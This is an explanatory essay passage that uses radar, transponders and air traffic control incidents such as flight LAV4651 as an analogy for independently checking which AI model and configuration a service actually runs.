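# Transponder reports and primary radar as a model for checking what an AI system says about itself

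## How radar and transponders identify aircraft, and what an AI system's identity consists of

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by following their positions on a display fed by two kinds of radar. Primary radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo, so it can locate an aircraft that transmits nothing. Secondary radar sends out a coded signal, and the aircraft's transponder replies with an identity code, an altitude or other data. Controllers get most of their information about an aircraft's identity and altitude from the transponder, while the primary echo shows only that something is there and where it is.

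Customers of artificial intelligence (AI) services rely on the equivalent of a transponder report. A hospital or software firm that pays for a particular AI model learns which model it is getting from the provider's label, and sometimes by asking the model. If the label is wrong, whether by mistake or to save money, the customer has no check as simple as a radar echo to reveal it.

### Primary radar

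A primary radar's antenna turns steadily and sends short pulses in a narrow beam. When a pulse strikes an aircraft, a little of the energy returns to the antenna. The pulse travels at the speed of light, c, and has to go out and come back, so a delay of t between pulse and echo puts the aircraft at a distance of

d = c × t / 2

A radar pulse travels at the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond. Because the pulse has to reach the aircraft and return, each microsecond of delay represents 150 metres of distance, and an echo that arrives after a millisecond comes from about 150 kilometres away. *Section 5. Surveillance Systems*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, explains that the aircraft lies in the direction the antenna was pointing when the echo arrived. An antenna that covers aircraft en route takes about ten seconds to turn once, according to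 *Surveillance*, an article in SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety. A jet airliner flies about 2.5 kilometres in that time. Errors in the angle also matter more at longer range, where a tenth of a degree amounts to 350 metres at 200 kilometres, compared with 17 metres at 10 kilometres.

Civil radar usually does not measure height. Its beam is narrow from side to side but tall, and an echo from the top of the beam looks the same as one from the bottom. An echo that returns after 133 microseconds comes from an aircraft 20 kilometres from the antenna in a straight line. The aircraft could be near the ground 20 kilometres away, or at a height of 10 kilometres above a point 17.3 kilometres away. Specialised radars that also scan up and down can estimate height.

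The echo also doesn't identify the aircraft. Before transponders, controllers typically identified an aircraft by asking its pilot to turn and watching for the blip that turned. The FAA manual calls identifying primary targets and keeping track of them "a long and tedious task".

Primary radar also has blind spots. The FAA lists mountains that hide low aircraft, temperature inversions that bend the beam, and wind farms, over which a radar can lose an aircraft at any altitude. Small aeroplanes reflect less than large ones. Movement towards or away from the radar shifts the frequency of the echo, according to *Volume 11 Radar*, a manual on a British government site. The equipment can use these shifts to filter out stationary objects such as hills and buildings. An aircraft flying straight across the beam is neither approaching nor receding, so the equipment can filter it out too. A pilot who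 knows about these gaps can use them to avoid detection, but cannot, with ordinary civil equipment, make the echo come back from a place where the aircraft is not.

### Secondary radar

Secondary radar grew out of the need to identify friendly aircraft, which became very apparent at the start of the Second World War, as Bowden (1985) recounts in *The story of IFF (Identification Friend or Foe)*. A US Navy text in the online archive ibiblio describes the first answer, a unit on Royal Air Force planes that produced an extra pulse on the screen beside the echo. Operators took an echo without the pulse to be hostile. This rule treated a missing pulse as evidence, so a friendly aircraft with a broken unit would have been judged hostile. Later military sets sent coded replies, with 64 possible identities at first and eventually 4,096. In 1954 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO),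 a United Nations agency, began to standardise a civil version. The FAA's *Chapter 4. Air Traffic Control* describes the civil identity mode, Mode A, as identical to military Mode 3.

The ground station sends queries on 1030 MHz and the transponder replies on 1090 MHz. In the older modes, the station requests identity with two pulses 8 microseconds apart and altitude with two pulses 21 microseconds apart. Because the transponder transmits its own signal, the reply is much stronger than an echo, so a light aircraft that barely registers on primary radar can show up clearly.

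The ground station also times the reply, subtracts the transponder's short fixed delay, and works out the aircraft's distance and direction much as primary radar does. SKYbrary classes secondary radar as "cooperative" because it needs equipment on the aircraft, and as "independent" because the ground station calculates the position. For checking a report, it is useful to apply a stricter standard and call a measurement independent only if the party being checked neither sends the information nor can set it. Secondary radar's position doesn't meet this standard, because a transponder that answered ten microseconds late would make the aircraft appear 1.5 kilometres farther away than it was, and one that stopped answering would make the aircraft disappear from secondary radar.

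A Mode A interrogation requests an aircraft's identity code. The reply has room for twelve information pulses, each present or absent, which makes 2¹² = 4,096 possible codes. Controllers and pilots write them as four digits from 0 to 7. *The rules of radar*, by Britain's main air traffic service, NATS, describes how a flight receives its code before departure and the pilot enters it into the transponder. The reply does not contain the callsign shown on the controller's screen. A ground computer uses the code to look up the callsign, which works only because the ground system has a record of which flight was given that code. American pilots flying by sight all set 1200 unless told otherwise, so that code does not identify a particular aircraft.

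A few codes report a condition. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol IV* (2025), whose draft text copies the ICAO standard, reserves 7500 for unlawful interference such as a hijacking, 7600 for radio failure and 7700 for an emergency. Ground equipment must recognise all three immediately. Under the FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, a rulebook for controllers, a controller starts the hijacking procedure on observing 7500 and the lost-communications procedure on observing 7600. Pilots can set these codes by accident, so the FAA advises a pilot changing from 2700 to 7200 to go by way of 2200, since passing through 7700 would raise a false alarm. No radar can confirm any of these codes, because an airliner returns the same echo after a hijacking as before it.

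Mode C adds altitude, in steps of 100 feet. An onboard sensor measures the outside air pressure and converts it to a height, taking 1013.25 hectopascals as the pressure at zero. The pilot's altimeter setting does not affect this pressure altitude. When the transponder has no altitude to send, it returns only the two pulses that frame a reply, so the controller knows that the altitude is missing. A faulty sensor is harder to notice because it can produce a plausible altitude.

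By the 1970s American engineers were designing a successor, Mode S, with the S for "selective". Orlando and Drouilhet (1982) set out the design for the FAA in *Mode S Beacon System*. Under the older system every aircraft in the beam replied to every interrogation, and replies from neighbouring aircraft could overlap. Mode S gives each aircraft a 24-bit address, which the ground station includes in the interrogation. To learn the addresses, the station sends an "all-call" that any Mode S transponder may answer. It lists each new address with the aircraft's approximate position, then interrogates the listed aircraft one at a time, timing the interrogations so that the replies don't overlap. It can also instruct a listed transponder to ignore further all-calls. If addressed interrogations stop for about 16 seconds, the instruction lapses and another station can pick up the aircraft.

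Twenty-four bits allow almost 17 million addresses, and the state allocates one when it registers the aircraft (Bodart, 2021, *Mode S Surveillance Principle*). SKYbrary's *Mode S* adds that Mode S transponders also send the callsign, the altitude in 25-foot steps where the sensor allows, and on many aircraft the heading, the speed and the altitude the crew has selected. The selected altitude lets a controller catch a misheard instruction before the aircraft acts on it. The address is far more durable than a Mode A code, but somebody still had to program it in at installation, and on airliners the crew usually types in the callsign before the flight.

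With Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft transmits without being interrogated. It works out its own position, usually from navigation satellites, and broadcasts it about once a second with its velocity, address and callsign. Even the position is therefore a cooperative report, meaning information the checker receives only because the checked party sends it. SKYbrary warns that where ADS-B is the only source, someone could "create" an aircraft that does not exist. Another technique, multilateration, calculates where a transponder signal came from by comparing the times at which it reaches several ground receivers.

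| Source | What the controller gets | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Primary radar | Distance and direction, with no name or height | A detectable echo and a clear path; no equipment on board |
| Secondary radar, timing of the reply | Distance and direction | A working transponder; the ground station does the calculation |
| Mode A | A four-digit code, including the status codes | The code the pilot has set, and the ground's record of who has which code |
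| Mode C | Pressure altitude in 100-foot steps | The aircraft's pressure sensor and encoder |
| Mode S | 24-bit address, callsign, finer altitude and often flight data | The installer's and crew's entries, and instruments on board |
| ADS-B | Position, velocity and identity, about once a second | The aircraft's own navigation equipment and transmitter |
| Multilateration | Position | A transponder that transmits, and several receivers in range |

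Only primary radar, in the top row, needs no equipment on the aircraft, and it provides the least information. According to SKYbrary, some countries have no primary radar, and an aircraft's track disappears there if its transponder fails. Where both kinds of radar exist, the ground system matches radar echoes to transponder replies, which links the reported identity to a measured position.

### The parts of an AI service

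An aircraft is one object in one place. An AI service is harder to pin down, because several separately adjustable parts produce each answer.

The central part of an AI system is its model. A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. The system adds one of these to the text and repeats the computation. The *weights* are the numbers used in that computation, often many billions of them, and training sets their values. Some developers publish the weights, so any company with suitable computers can run the model. Others keep the weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text and receive an answer. The request names the model by its *version string*, the provider's label for it, made up of a name and date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The customer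 often has only that string to identify the model.

Much else happens between the request and the answer. The provider may put a *system prompt* before the customer's text, containing standing instructions on tone, permitted subjects or the name the model should use. Filters, often small models themselves, may block a question or replace an answer. Sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses among likely next words; at one extreme, it always takes the most probable. Routing sends the request to one of many machines, which may be set up differently. A provider may also test a new configuration on some users or run a different one in another country.

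The weights can also change form. *Quantization* means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it fits on fewer chips. Since 4 bits can represent only 16 values, each weight is rounded to the nearest one. Practical schemes rescale the weights in small groups to reduce the rounding error, and most answers may come out much the same. Differences appear where two candidate words have nearly equal scores. If they score 5.02 and 5.00, a small rounding error can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the other word.

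The *served system* is everything that shapes an AI service's answer, including the weights, the number format, the system prompt, the filters, the sampling settings, the software and the routing. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) defines the system similarly, but also includes hardware and any documents the service retrieves. According to the paper, a public model name leads to a service "whose configuration is composed at request time and changes routinely".

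Two services running the same weights can behave very differently. Suppose two hosting companies download the same published model and list it under the same name. The first runs it at 16 bits with no system prompt and no filter. The second quantizes it to 4 bits, adds a system prompt telling it to refer all questions about medicines to a pharmacist, and installs a filter that replaces any answer containing a dose with an apology. When a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day, the first service gives a figure and a warning about the liver, while the second recommends asking a pharmacist. Both companies can truthfully claim to run the model they advertise. But a test of the first service's medical answers would reveal very little about the second's, and a customer who switched between them because the names matched would be relying on a test of a different system.

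Ristea and Mavroudis define when an identifier is stable. Let i be an identifier, such as a version string, and let c be the circumstances of a request (the time, region and account). Let r(i; c) be the configuration that answers. The identifier is stable over a set of circumstances if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in the set. Ordinary software can get this property from a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file, because any change to the file gives a different hash. A version string isn't computed from the system it labels, so it stays accurate only as long as the provider keeps it accurate. Ristea and Mavroudis present evidence that the system behind a fixed label does change.

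An AI system's identity is harder for a customer to check than a Mode A code is for a controller. The controller's system issued the code and can detect when the wrong one comes back. With an AI service, the provider chooses the label, attaches it to the answer and runs the machines behind it, so the customer has no independent record to compare it with. The model cannot verify the label either, because it cannot read its own weights or trace the route a request took, and a line in the system prompt can supply the name it gives when a user asks. Its name, version and running configuration all reach the customer as cooperative reports. A controller with only such reports would look for the primary radar echo. The customer likewise needs to know which of the system's statements can be checked against something the system does not control.

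## How controllers check a transponder report

An aircraft's position is the easiest part of its report to check, because primary radar measures it too. The primary and secondary radar antennas often turn together on one mount, so each sweep gives the ground computer a list of echoes and a list of transponder reports. The computer has to match the echoes and reports that came from the same aircraft.

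### Position

Suppose an aircraft is 60 kilometres from the radar. The primary pulse returns after 400 microseconds, and each microsecond of round-trip time corresponds to 150 metres of distance, which gives 60 kilometres. The secondary radar sends a Mode A interrogation and receives a reply after 403 microseconds, because the transponder takes time to answer. The standard that the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji reproduces sets this delay at 3 microseconds, counted from the last pulse of the interrogation to the first pulse of the reply. If the ground station didn't subtract the delay, it would place the aircraft 450 metres too far away. With the delay subtracted, both radars give 60 kilometres.

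A primary radar echo and a transponder reply from the same aircraft rarely give exactly the same position. The standard allows a transponder to reply up to half a microsecond early or late, which shifts the measured distance by up to 75 metres, and each radar adds its own errors in distance and angle. The software has to allow for a small gap without pairing the reply with a neighbouring aircraft's echo.

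Gertz (1977), in *The ATCRBS Mode of DABS*, a design report for the FAA, describes a simple method. The software puts a box around each transponder report, with one side measured in distance and the other in angle, and looks for echoes inside it. If several echoes fall inside, it picks the one with the smallest value of

d = 100 × (Δρ / ρ_box + Δθ / θ_box)

where Δρ and Δθ are the differences in distance and angle, and ρ_box and θ_box are the dimensions of the box. It then marks the transponder report as "reinforced" and the echo as "used", so that the same echo cannot support a second report. A report with an empty box stays unreinforced.

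A statistical version of the test compares each gap with the error to be expected in it. Suppose that when an echo and a reply really do come from one aircraft, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 100 metres in range and 250 metres across the beam. (These are illustrative figures.) The computer finds an echo and a reply that differ by 150 metres in range and 400 metres across. It divides each gap by its expected error, squares the results and adds them:

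D² = (150/100)² + (400/250)² = 2.25 + 2.56 ≈ 4.8

If the errors are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a true pair has a chance of e^(−x/2) of giving a D² above x. That chance is 1% when x is 9.2, so a limit of 9.2 keeps 99% of true pairs. This pair passes. About 9% of true pairs would lie even farther apart. Now widen the gap across the beam to 900 metres:

D² = (150/100)² + (900/250)² = 2.25 + 12.96 ≈ 15.2

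The pair fails. Only about one true pair in 2,000 would do this badly, and more likely the echo and the reply come from different aircraft or one of the radars has a fault.

The range figure is close to what real equipment has to achieve. The Swiss Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Final report on Skyguide radar systems* (2002) quotes the standard of EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, which limits a secondary radar's random error to 70 metres in range and 0.08 degrees in angle. If both radars just met the range limit, the difference between their range readings would have a standard deviation of √(70² + 70²), or 99 metres. The figure across the beam is looser. At 60 kilometres, 0.08 degrees is only 84 metres, but primary radar is usually less accurate than secondary radar.

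The error across the beam is an error of angle, so it grows with distance. An error of 250 metres at 60 kilometres is an angle of 0.24 degrees, which amounts to 500 metres at 120 kilometres. At that distance, the 900-metre gap that failed before gives a D² of about 5.5 and passes. The check therefore allows larger errors in the reported position when an aircraft is farther from the radar.

The calculation also assumes that the errors scatter around zero. A radar whose north mark is slightly out of line shifts every aircraft's measured position the same way. ICAO's *Guidance Material on Issues to Be Considered in ATC Multi-Sensor Fusion Processing* (2008) points out that technicians align the mark by hand and that significant errors are "not unknown". A gap between reply and echo suggests a transponder fault if it affects one aircraft, and a ground equipment fault if it affects every aircraft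 in the same direction. The standard in Fiji's text requires regular monitoring of a secondary radar's accuracy and allows a primary radar alongside it to serve as the monitor. An older edition of the FAA rulebook had controllers compare the two radars themselves. If they could not verify the secondary radar's range, they could use its targets only to warn pilots about other traffic.

Agreement between an echo and a reply is strong evidence of a real aircraft because the two radars go wrong in different ways. Primary radar picks up birds, weather and road vehicles, none of which sends a code. Secondary radar can show an aircraft where there is none when a reply bounces off a hangar, and replies from different aircraft can overlap. For both radars to show the same false aircraft, a flock of birds, for example, would have to be flying where the reflected reply places the aircraft.

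Gertz's design takes advantage of this. The software normally discards a new report built from just one Mode A reply and one Mode C reply, because stray replies to other radars often produce such pairs. If there is a primary radar echo in the same place, the software keeps the report and is also less likely to reject the target as a reflection. In 1977 this was still a plan, because the primary radars then in service produced too many false echoes to test it. By the time of Gertz (1994), an add-on processor for the FAA's ASR-9 airport radar included a step that merged transponder and primary radar reports.

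Many echoes and replies remain unpaired. An unpaired reply may be a reflection, or it may come from a real aircraft that the primary radar cannot detect. *Surveillance Processing in the Mode S Sensor* (Gertz, 1987) describes a further test for reflections. If two targets carry the same supposedly unique code, the software can usually reject the more distant one, because a signal reflected off a building travels farther than a direct one.

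A radar echo with no matching transponder reply may be a bird, or an aircraft whose transponder is off, broken or briefly blocked from the antenna by the aircraft's wing. In the 1977 design, the software can use such an echo to continue the track of an aircraft whose replies have just stopped. The callsign stays on the screen, but until the replies resume, the software matches it to the aircraft by position alone. If two aircraft cross during that time, their callsigns could be swapped.

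In some places, controllers have no primary radar echo to compare with the transponder report. The FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar* allows them to use secondary radar alone in Class A airspace, which in the United States runs from 18,000 to 60,000 feet. They may also do so at lower altitudes where secondary coverage extends beyond primary, where the primary radar is out of service, or where an area never had one. The remaining check is whether the reported movement is physically possible. ICAO's guidance suggests this check for ADS-B, using the example of an aircraft that appears to travel 25 miles between two messages a second or less apart. The check catches a sudden jump like this, but not a false track that moves at a normal airliner's speed.

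### Identity

A match between an echo and a reply shows that an object is at the place the reply came from, but not which aircraft it is. If two pilots entered each other's codes by mistake, both replies would still match their echoes, and each aircraft would appear under the other's callsign.

Controllers check the name mostly by comparing it with records on the ground. The FAA requires them to keep monitoring the codes in their area and to tell a pilot when the assigned code is not showing. This catches pilots who forgot to change the code or mistyped it, unless the wrong code is assigned to another aircraft.

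The signal can also change in transit. The Swiss investigators noted that Mode A and Mode C replies have no error checking. Every pattern of pulses is a possible code, so one misread pulse can turn 1200 into 1300, and the reply contains nothing to show the error. Software can catch such errors by comparing the code with the one the same track had on earlier sweeps. Gertz's 1987 paper describes this repair and another for cases where two aircraft at about the same distance reply together and the software gives each one the other's identity code. The software detects the swap by comparing the reports with existing tracks, then exchanges the codes.

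Mode S messages include a checksum, a number computed from the contents before transmission. According to ICAO, it detects virtually all errors introduced during transmission. It can't detect a wrong entry, so a callsign that the crew typed incorrectly will arrive intact, with a valid checksum.

Two alerts warn controllers of wrong entries in ADS-B. The first appears when the broadcast callsign differs from the one in the flight plan, such as ABC132 instead of ABC123, and the controller then tells the crew. The second appears when aircraft in the same service area broadcast the same 24-bit address, which ought to be unique. The FAA warns that without radar reinforcement, the system may then lose track of one or both aircraft. With primary radar, the controller could still see two echoes but could not tell from them which aircraft had the wrong address. If either problem endangers the control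 of traffic, the controller tells the aircraft to stop its ADS-B transmissions.

All of these checks test whether what the aircraft sent is consistent with what somebody wrote down earlier. An aircraft could pass them all by sending the callsign and code of another flight that was still on the ground.

Controllers can still identify an aircraft the older way, from its radar echo alone. The FAA's *Section 3. Radar Identification* permits three methods. In the first, used at take-off, the tower notifies the radar controller of each departure, and the radar controller looks for a new target within a mile of the end of the runway. In the second, a pilot reports being over a known point, and the controller finds an echo there moving in the direction the pilot gives.

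The third method is to order a turn. The pilot first reports a position, so that the controller knows the aircraft is within radar coverage and the area shown on the screen. The controller then gives a new heading that requires a turn of at least 30 degrees and watches the screen. If exactly one echo turns, the controller has identified the aircraft.

Each condition prevents a particular mistake. Without the position report, the aircraft could turn beyond the edge of the screen while a different one happened to turn in view. If two echoes turn, the controller cannot tell which one is the aircraft that was told to turn. A note to the rule in *Section 3. Radar Identification* adds that the turn should not follow a normal route, since an aircraft flying that route would have turned there anyway.

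The method is strong because the controller chooses the manoeuvre and the aircraft has to physically carry it out, so nothing the crew entered before take-off can produce the right response. But it shows only that the person on the radio is flying the aircraft that made the echo. It doesn't verify the callsign, so a pilot who gave a false one and then turned as ordered would pass.

The same approach is quicker through the transponder. The controller can ask the pilot to press the IDENT button, which adds a pulse to the replies for 15 to 30 seconds and highlights the target on the screen. The controller can also ask the pilot to change to a particular code, or to switch the transponder to standby for several sweeps and then back on, so that the target disappears and returns. Each method shows which transponder the pilot is operating. This is usually enough, but the evidence now comes from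 the transponder, which is the equipment being checked.

When targets are close together, or more than one seems to have responded, the FAA tells controllers to identify an aircraft by more than one method. If they still doubt its identity, they must identify it again or stop providing radar service. Identifying aircraft by echo also makes more work. *Radar Contact*, a FLYING magazine article on flying without a transponder, describes pilots reporting every change of altitude by voice and controllers handing the flight over to each other by telephone or in person rather than automatically.

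### Altitude

Ordinary primary radar does not check altitude. If the transponder of an aircraft at 15,000 feet reported 5,000, the report would still match the aircraft's echo, because neither primary nor secondary radar measures height. A gross error might be detectable when two radars at different sites track the same aircraft at close range. Converting a straight-line distance to a map position requires the altitude, so a false altitude would make the two radars show the aircraft in different places. The effect is small at long range, and this is no substitute for measuring height.

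Controllers ask the pilot for the aircraft's altitude and compare it with the Mode C readout. Under the FAA's rules, the readout is valid if the two differ by less than 300 feet, so a readout of 8,300 feet is invalid if the pilot reports 8,000. The controller has to validate the readout when a track first appears or resumes after an interruption, after an unreliable readout, and in many cases when another facility hands over the aircraft. A controller who cannot validate the readout may not use it to keep the aircraft apart from others.

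When the pilot's altitude and the transponder's disagree, either could be wrong. Below 18,000 feet, American pilots set their altimeters to the local air pressure. A pilot whose setting is off by 10 hectopascals will read an altitude about 270 feet off and fly that far from the assigned altitude. The transponder is right in that case, because it always uses the standard pressure and the ground system makes the local correction. The controller therefore first gives the correct setting and asks the pilot to confirm the altitude. At 18,000 feet and above, where everyone uses the standard pressure, the controller verifies that the pilot has set it. If the readout still disagrees, the controller tells the pilot to turn off altitude reporting, because an unreliable altitude is considered worse than none.

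How much this check is worth depends on whether the two readings have separate origins, and often they don't. Outside air reaches both the altimeter and the transponder's altitude sensor through small holes in the fuselage called static ports. On many light aircraft the two instruments draw on the same pipe, and on airliners a single air data computer can supply both the pilot's display and the transponder. Write h for the true altitude, s for any error in the shared air supply, and a and b for the separate errors of the altimeter and the transponder. The pilot then reads h + s + a, the transponder sends h + s + b, and the controller compares them:

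(h + s + a) − (h + s + b) = a − b

Comparing the transponder's altitude readout with the altitude the pilot reads from the altimeter can reveal faulty encoders, bad wiring and wrong pressure settings, but not a fault in anything the two instruments share. If ice blocks the static ports at 8,000 feet, the altimeter and the encoder can both stay at 8,000 while the aircraft climbs or descends. The two altitudes still agree, so the readout still counts as valid.

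The international standard requires the transmitted altitude to be within 125 feet, 95% of the time, of the pressure altitude that the crew or autopilot uses to fly the assigned profile, so the controller's readout is a good guide to what the cockpit instruments show. The standard does not remove the problem, because taking both altitudes from one source is an easy way to comply.

The FAA allows two other ways to validate a readout. A controller can confirm by voice that it exactly equals a readout another facility has already validated, but both facilities are receiving the same transponder, so this mainly tests the ground equipment. While the aircraft is on the airport, the controller can also compare the readout with the field elevation, again with a margin of 300 feet. This is better evidence because the aircraft has no influence over the surveyed elevation, so a shared error would show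 up. However, the comparison only works on the ground, so it can't catch faults that begin in the air.

These errors matter more at cruising height. A pressure error of 1 hectopascal shifts the altitude by about 27 feet near sea level, but by nearly 90 feet at 35,000 feet, where the air is thin. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet above or below each other under reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM) rules. Aviation authorities therefore needed to know the true heights of these aircraft, and they found a way to measure them from the ground.

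The technique is multilateration, the comparison of a signal's arrival times at several receivers. If the aircraft is at position r and transmits at time T, a receiver at position rᵢ picks up the signal at time tᵢ, where

c × (tᵢ − T) = distance from r to rᵢ

Nobody on the ground knows T. But subtracting one receiver's equation from another's removes it, and what remains is the difference between two distances:

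c × (tᵢ − tⱼ) = (distance from r to rᵢ) − (distance from r to rⱼ)

Four receivers give three independent differences, enough to solve for the aircraft's three coordinates, including its height. A fifth gives an extra equation for checking the answer. A height-monitoring unit of the kind ICAO describes has one master station and four others, and covers aircraft that pass within about 35 to 45 nautical miles (65 to 83 kilometres). *Height Monitoring Units (HMU)*, a reference article on the equipment, says the unit produces one position a second and builds a track from these positions.

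The timing has to be very precise. If one receiver is directly under an aircraft flying at an altitude of 10 kilometres and another is 50 kilometres to the side, a climb of 30 metres (about 100 feet) takes the aircraft 30 metres farther from the first receiver but only 6 metres farther from the second. The difference in arrival times changes by 80 billionths of a second.

A late reply makes a secondary radar misjudge an aircraft's distance, but it doesn't affect multilateration, because the delay is the same at every receiver and so the differences in arrival time don't change. An aircraft can avoid being located this way by not transmitting, but with one ordinary transponder it can't control where the receivers place it. Receivers can check an ADS-B position in the same way, and a specification from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, covers ground sensors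 that validate these broadcasts.

A transponder reports a pressure, so a measured height in feet above the sea isn't enough to check it. According to FAA's *ASE Monitoring*, analysts compare the aircraft's true height with the true height at which the air has the pressure its altimeter reading corresponds to. That second height varies with the weather. Suppose the transponder reports 35,000 feet, and weather data place that pressure at 35,600 feet that day. If the receivers measure the aircraft at 35,750 feet, it is flying 150 feet above the pressure level its instruments show. Engineers call this difference altimetry system error.

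This is a periodic test of an aircraft's equipment, and controllers don't see the result while the aircraft is flying past. The test gives some assurance about the altitudes the aircraft reports on other days.

Most of these ground units are now gone. The FAA's *NAARMO RVSM Monitoring Methods*, updated in July 2025, lists the American ones as decommissioned. *Developments in Aircraft RVSM Height Monitoring in Europe* (Lewis, 2025) reports that EUROCONTROL removed its unit at Linz in 2025 and planned to remove the one at Geneva in 2026. The units cost less than a euro per result to operate, but after more than 20 years their parts were becoming obsolete, and replacements were impractically expensive to develop. EUROCONTROL's *Height Monitoring Unit (HMU) location chart* now shows only one unit, at Nattenheim in Germany.

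Both authorities are turning to the satellite-derived height that aircraft broadcast over ADS-B. Lewis compared the European version with the ground units on 4,883 tracks over two days in April 2025, and the two estimates of altimetry error were within 25 feet of each other for 85% of them. Satellite navigation doesn't depend on the static ports, so this method can detect a blocked port that wouldn't show on the pilot's altimeter. But the height is now a cooperative report, so the aircraft supplies both of the figures being compared. The method works well for finding unintentional faults in pressure instruments, which is what the authorities want it for, but it offers much less protection against false ADS-B data.

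### Which reports have an independent check

Primary radar can confirm where an aircraft is, but not its name or altitude. Controllers rely mainly on records and the crew to check those, as the table shows.

| What the aircraft or crew reports | What controllers or authorities compare it with | Is the comparison an independent measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Primary radar echo, or arrival times at several receivers | Yes, where the equipment has coverage |
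| Mode A code | The code the ground system assigned | No |
| Callsign | The flight plan and the pilot's voice report | No |
| 24-bit address | Other addresses in the same area | No, though it can reveal a duplicate |
| Which aircraft the pilot on the radio is flying | A turn the controller orders and watches on primary radar | Yes, but the callsign is still the pilot's word |
| Altitude in flight | The pilot's altimeter | No, and both may use the same static ports |
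| Altitude on the airport | The surveyed elevation of the field | Yes |
| Accuracy of the altimetry at cruising height | Height from multilateration, with weather data | Yes, but only as a periodic test near a ground unit |
| Emergency codes | Radio contact with the crew | No |

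## What happened when transponders failed, were switched off or misreported

On 21 July 2023, flight LAV4651, a Boeing 737 carrying 191 people from London Stansted to Tarbes in south-west France, stopped replying to secondary radar while cruising at 35,000 feet. Neither of the two civil controllers responsible for the flight noticed. About 20 minutes later, it crossed in front of another airliner at the same level, 2.6 nautical miles (4.8 kilometres) away, when the rules require 5 nautical miles. By then a military controller had seen it on primary radar and raised the alarm, but too late to keep the two aircraft the required distance apart.

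### Flight LAV4651

*Serious incident to the Boeing 737-809 registered EC-NGC operated by Albastar* (2025), a report by France's civil aviation accident investigators, the BEA, traces the transponder's failure to a transistor in its power supply. The transponder could still receive interrogations but could no longer transmit. Its last reply came just before 08:30:35 UTC.

The ground system began showing warnings beside the flight's symbol 12 seconds later. At 08:30:58 a marker showing the last known position replaced the symbol, and a window headed "Flights without track" opened next to it. Traffic was light. The two controllers were talking, and for just over four minutes neither had used the radio, the telephone or the mouse. When a pilot called at 08:31:20, the controller who handled the radio answered and went back to work. That controller later moved the window to the edge of the screen,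 and at 08:33:48 deleted the marker with one click. The second controller deleted it from the other screen within a minute. Each controller's pointer had rested on the marker for less than a second.

The controllers then forgot about the flight. One of them removed a reminder of a speed limit that had served only to keep another aircraft clear of LAV4651. At 08:44 the same warning window opened at the next control centre, near Bordeaux, where a controller also moved it aside. A colleague there assumed the flight was late.

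At about 08:48:38, 18 minutes after the failure, a military controller at Cinq-Mars-la-Pile telephoned the Bordeaux centre after noticing a primary radar echo without a transponder code approaching a restricted area. Less than two minutes later, the 737 came within 5 nautical miles of an Embraer 190 flying from Paris to Bilbao. Supervisors at the two civil centres were still asking each other about the flight when the two aircraft were closest, at 08:51:28. The Embraer's crew saw the 737 pass ahead and told their controller that it was missing from their display. The 737's crew eventually got through on the emergency frequency and changed to their second transponder, and the aircraft reappeared on radar at 08:55.

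France's military radars cover the whole country, so they probably provided an independent measurement for most of those 18 minutes. But the military controller found the echo without being asked to look for it, and the controllers separating the traffic did not have it on their screens.

The failure also disabled other protections. The alarm that warns controllers of converging aircraft uses transponder data, as does an airliner's collision-avoidance system, which interrogates nearby transponders and can instruct the crew to climb or descend. The Embraer's system could not detect the 737, although the 737's could still detect the Embraer. EUROCONTROL's *Operational Safety Study* (2014) had warned that this one fault could defeat every safeguard except the pilots seeing the other aircraft. This encounter was less dangerous than it sounds, as simulations showed that neither aircraft's system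 would have issued a warning even with both transponders working.

According to the BEA, the equipment encouraged controllers to delete these markers out of habit. Markers appeared regularly for military flights, transatlantic flights and aircraft outside the sector, and most needed no action. An identical marker appeared when an airliner under the controllers' care vanished. Deleting it took one click, with no confirmation and no need to consult the other controller. Both controllers had attended training on transponder failure within the previous nine months, and one recalled deleting the marker by reflex during the exercise. If an automated check raises mostly irrelevant alerts, the people using it may likewise dismiss an important one out of habit, and this applies to checks on an AI service too.

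The same centre had lost a flight's track for 27 minutes in May 2017, after a controller deleted the marker. In June 2023, a month before LAV4651, it took 17 minutes to recover another flight's track. The centre sent its controllers a reminder after each event, and both controllers of LAV4651 knew of the June reminder.

The pilots also missed the failure. The amber light that warns of a failed transponder is on a panel between their seats, outside their normal field of view, and no sound accompanies it. Investigators could not establish whether it lit during the flight. The crew also passed a compulsory reporting point without calling, as pilots often do when nobody asks for a report, and lost another chance to discover the problem.

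The BEA made four recommendations:

- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) should specify cockpit alerts that make a transponder failure easier to notice.
- EASA should write detailed requirements for the alerts that tell controllers about a lost track.
- The French air navigation provider should build a model of its safety risks and connect it to what happens in service.
- EASA should find out whether crews still use compulsory reporting points.

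None of the four would give civil controllers a primary radar picture.

### What controllers can see after a transponder fails

The lack of primary radar data was normal for French en-route control centres, which use only secondary radar, according to the BEA's *Interim Report on Three Incidents* (2025). Some approach units have a local primary radar, such as the one at Bordeaux airport, which reaches 80 nautical miles. The neighbouring centres at Maastricht and Brussels also receive primary data, and Brussels can automatically match an echo to a flight plan.

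The interim report covers three flights between September 2024 and April 2025 on which a faulty audio and radio management system disrupted the radios and transponders. Switching to the second transponder, the usual remedy, did not solve the problem because the fault was in the unit that controlled both transponders.

On 29 April 2025 the Reims centre lost sight of an Airbus flying from Alicante to Amsterdam. Maastricht could see it "as a primary target" but refused to accept it without a transponder or an altitude. Brussels also refused, saying it had no primary radar, but then found the aircraft on its screens. Meanwhile, the Reims controller had the crew fly circles in a part of the sector that had been empty. A Boeing 737 came within 3.9 nautical miles and about 1,400 feet of the circling Airbus. The controller could not see this loss of separation, and neither crew noticed it. Brussels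 and Amsterdam agreed to take the flight once they had a primary echo, and it landed at its destination.

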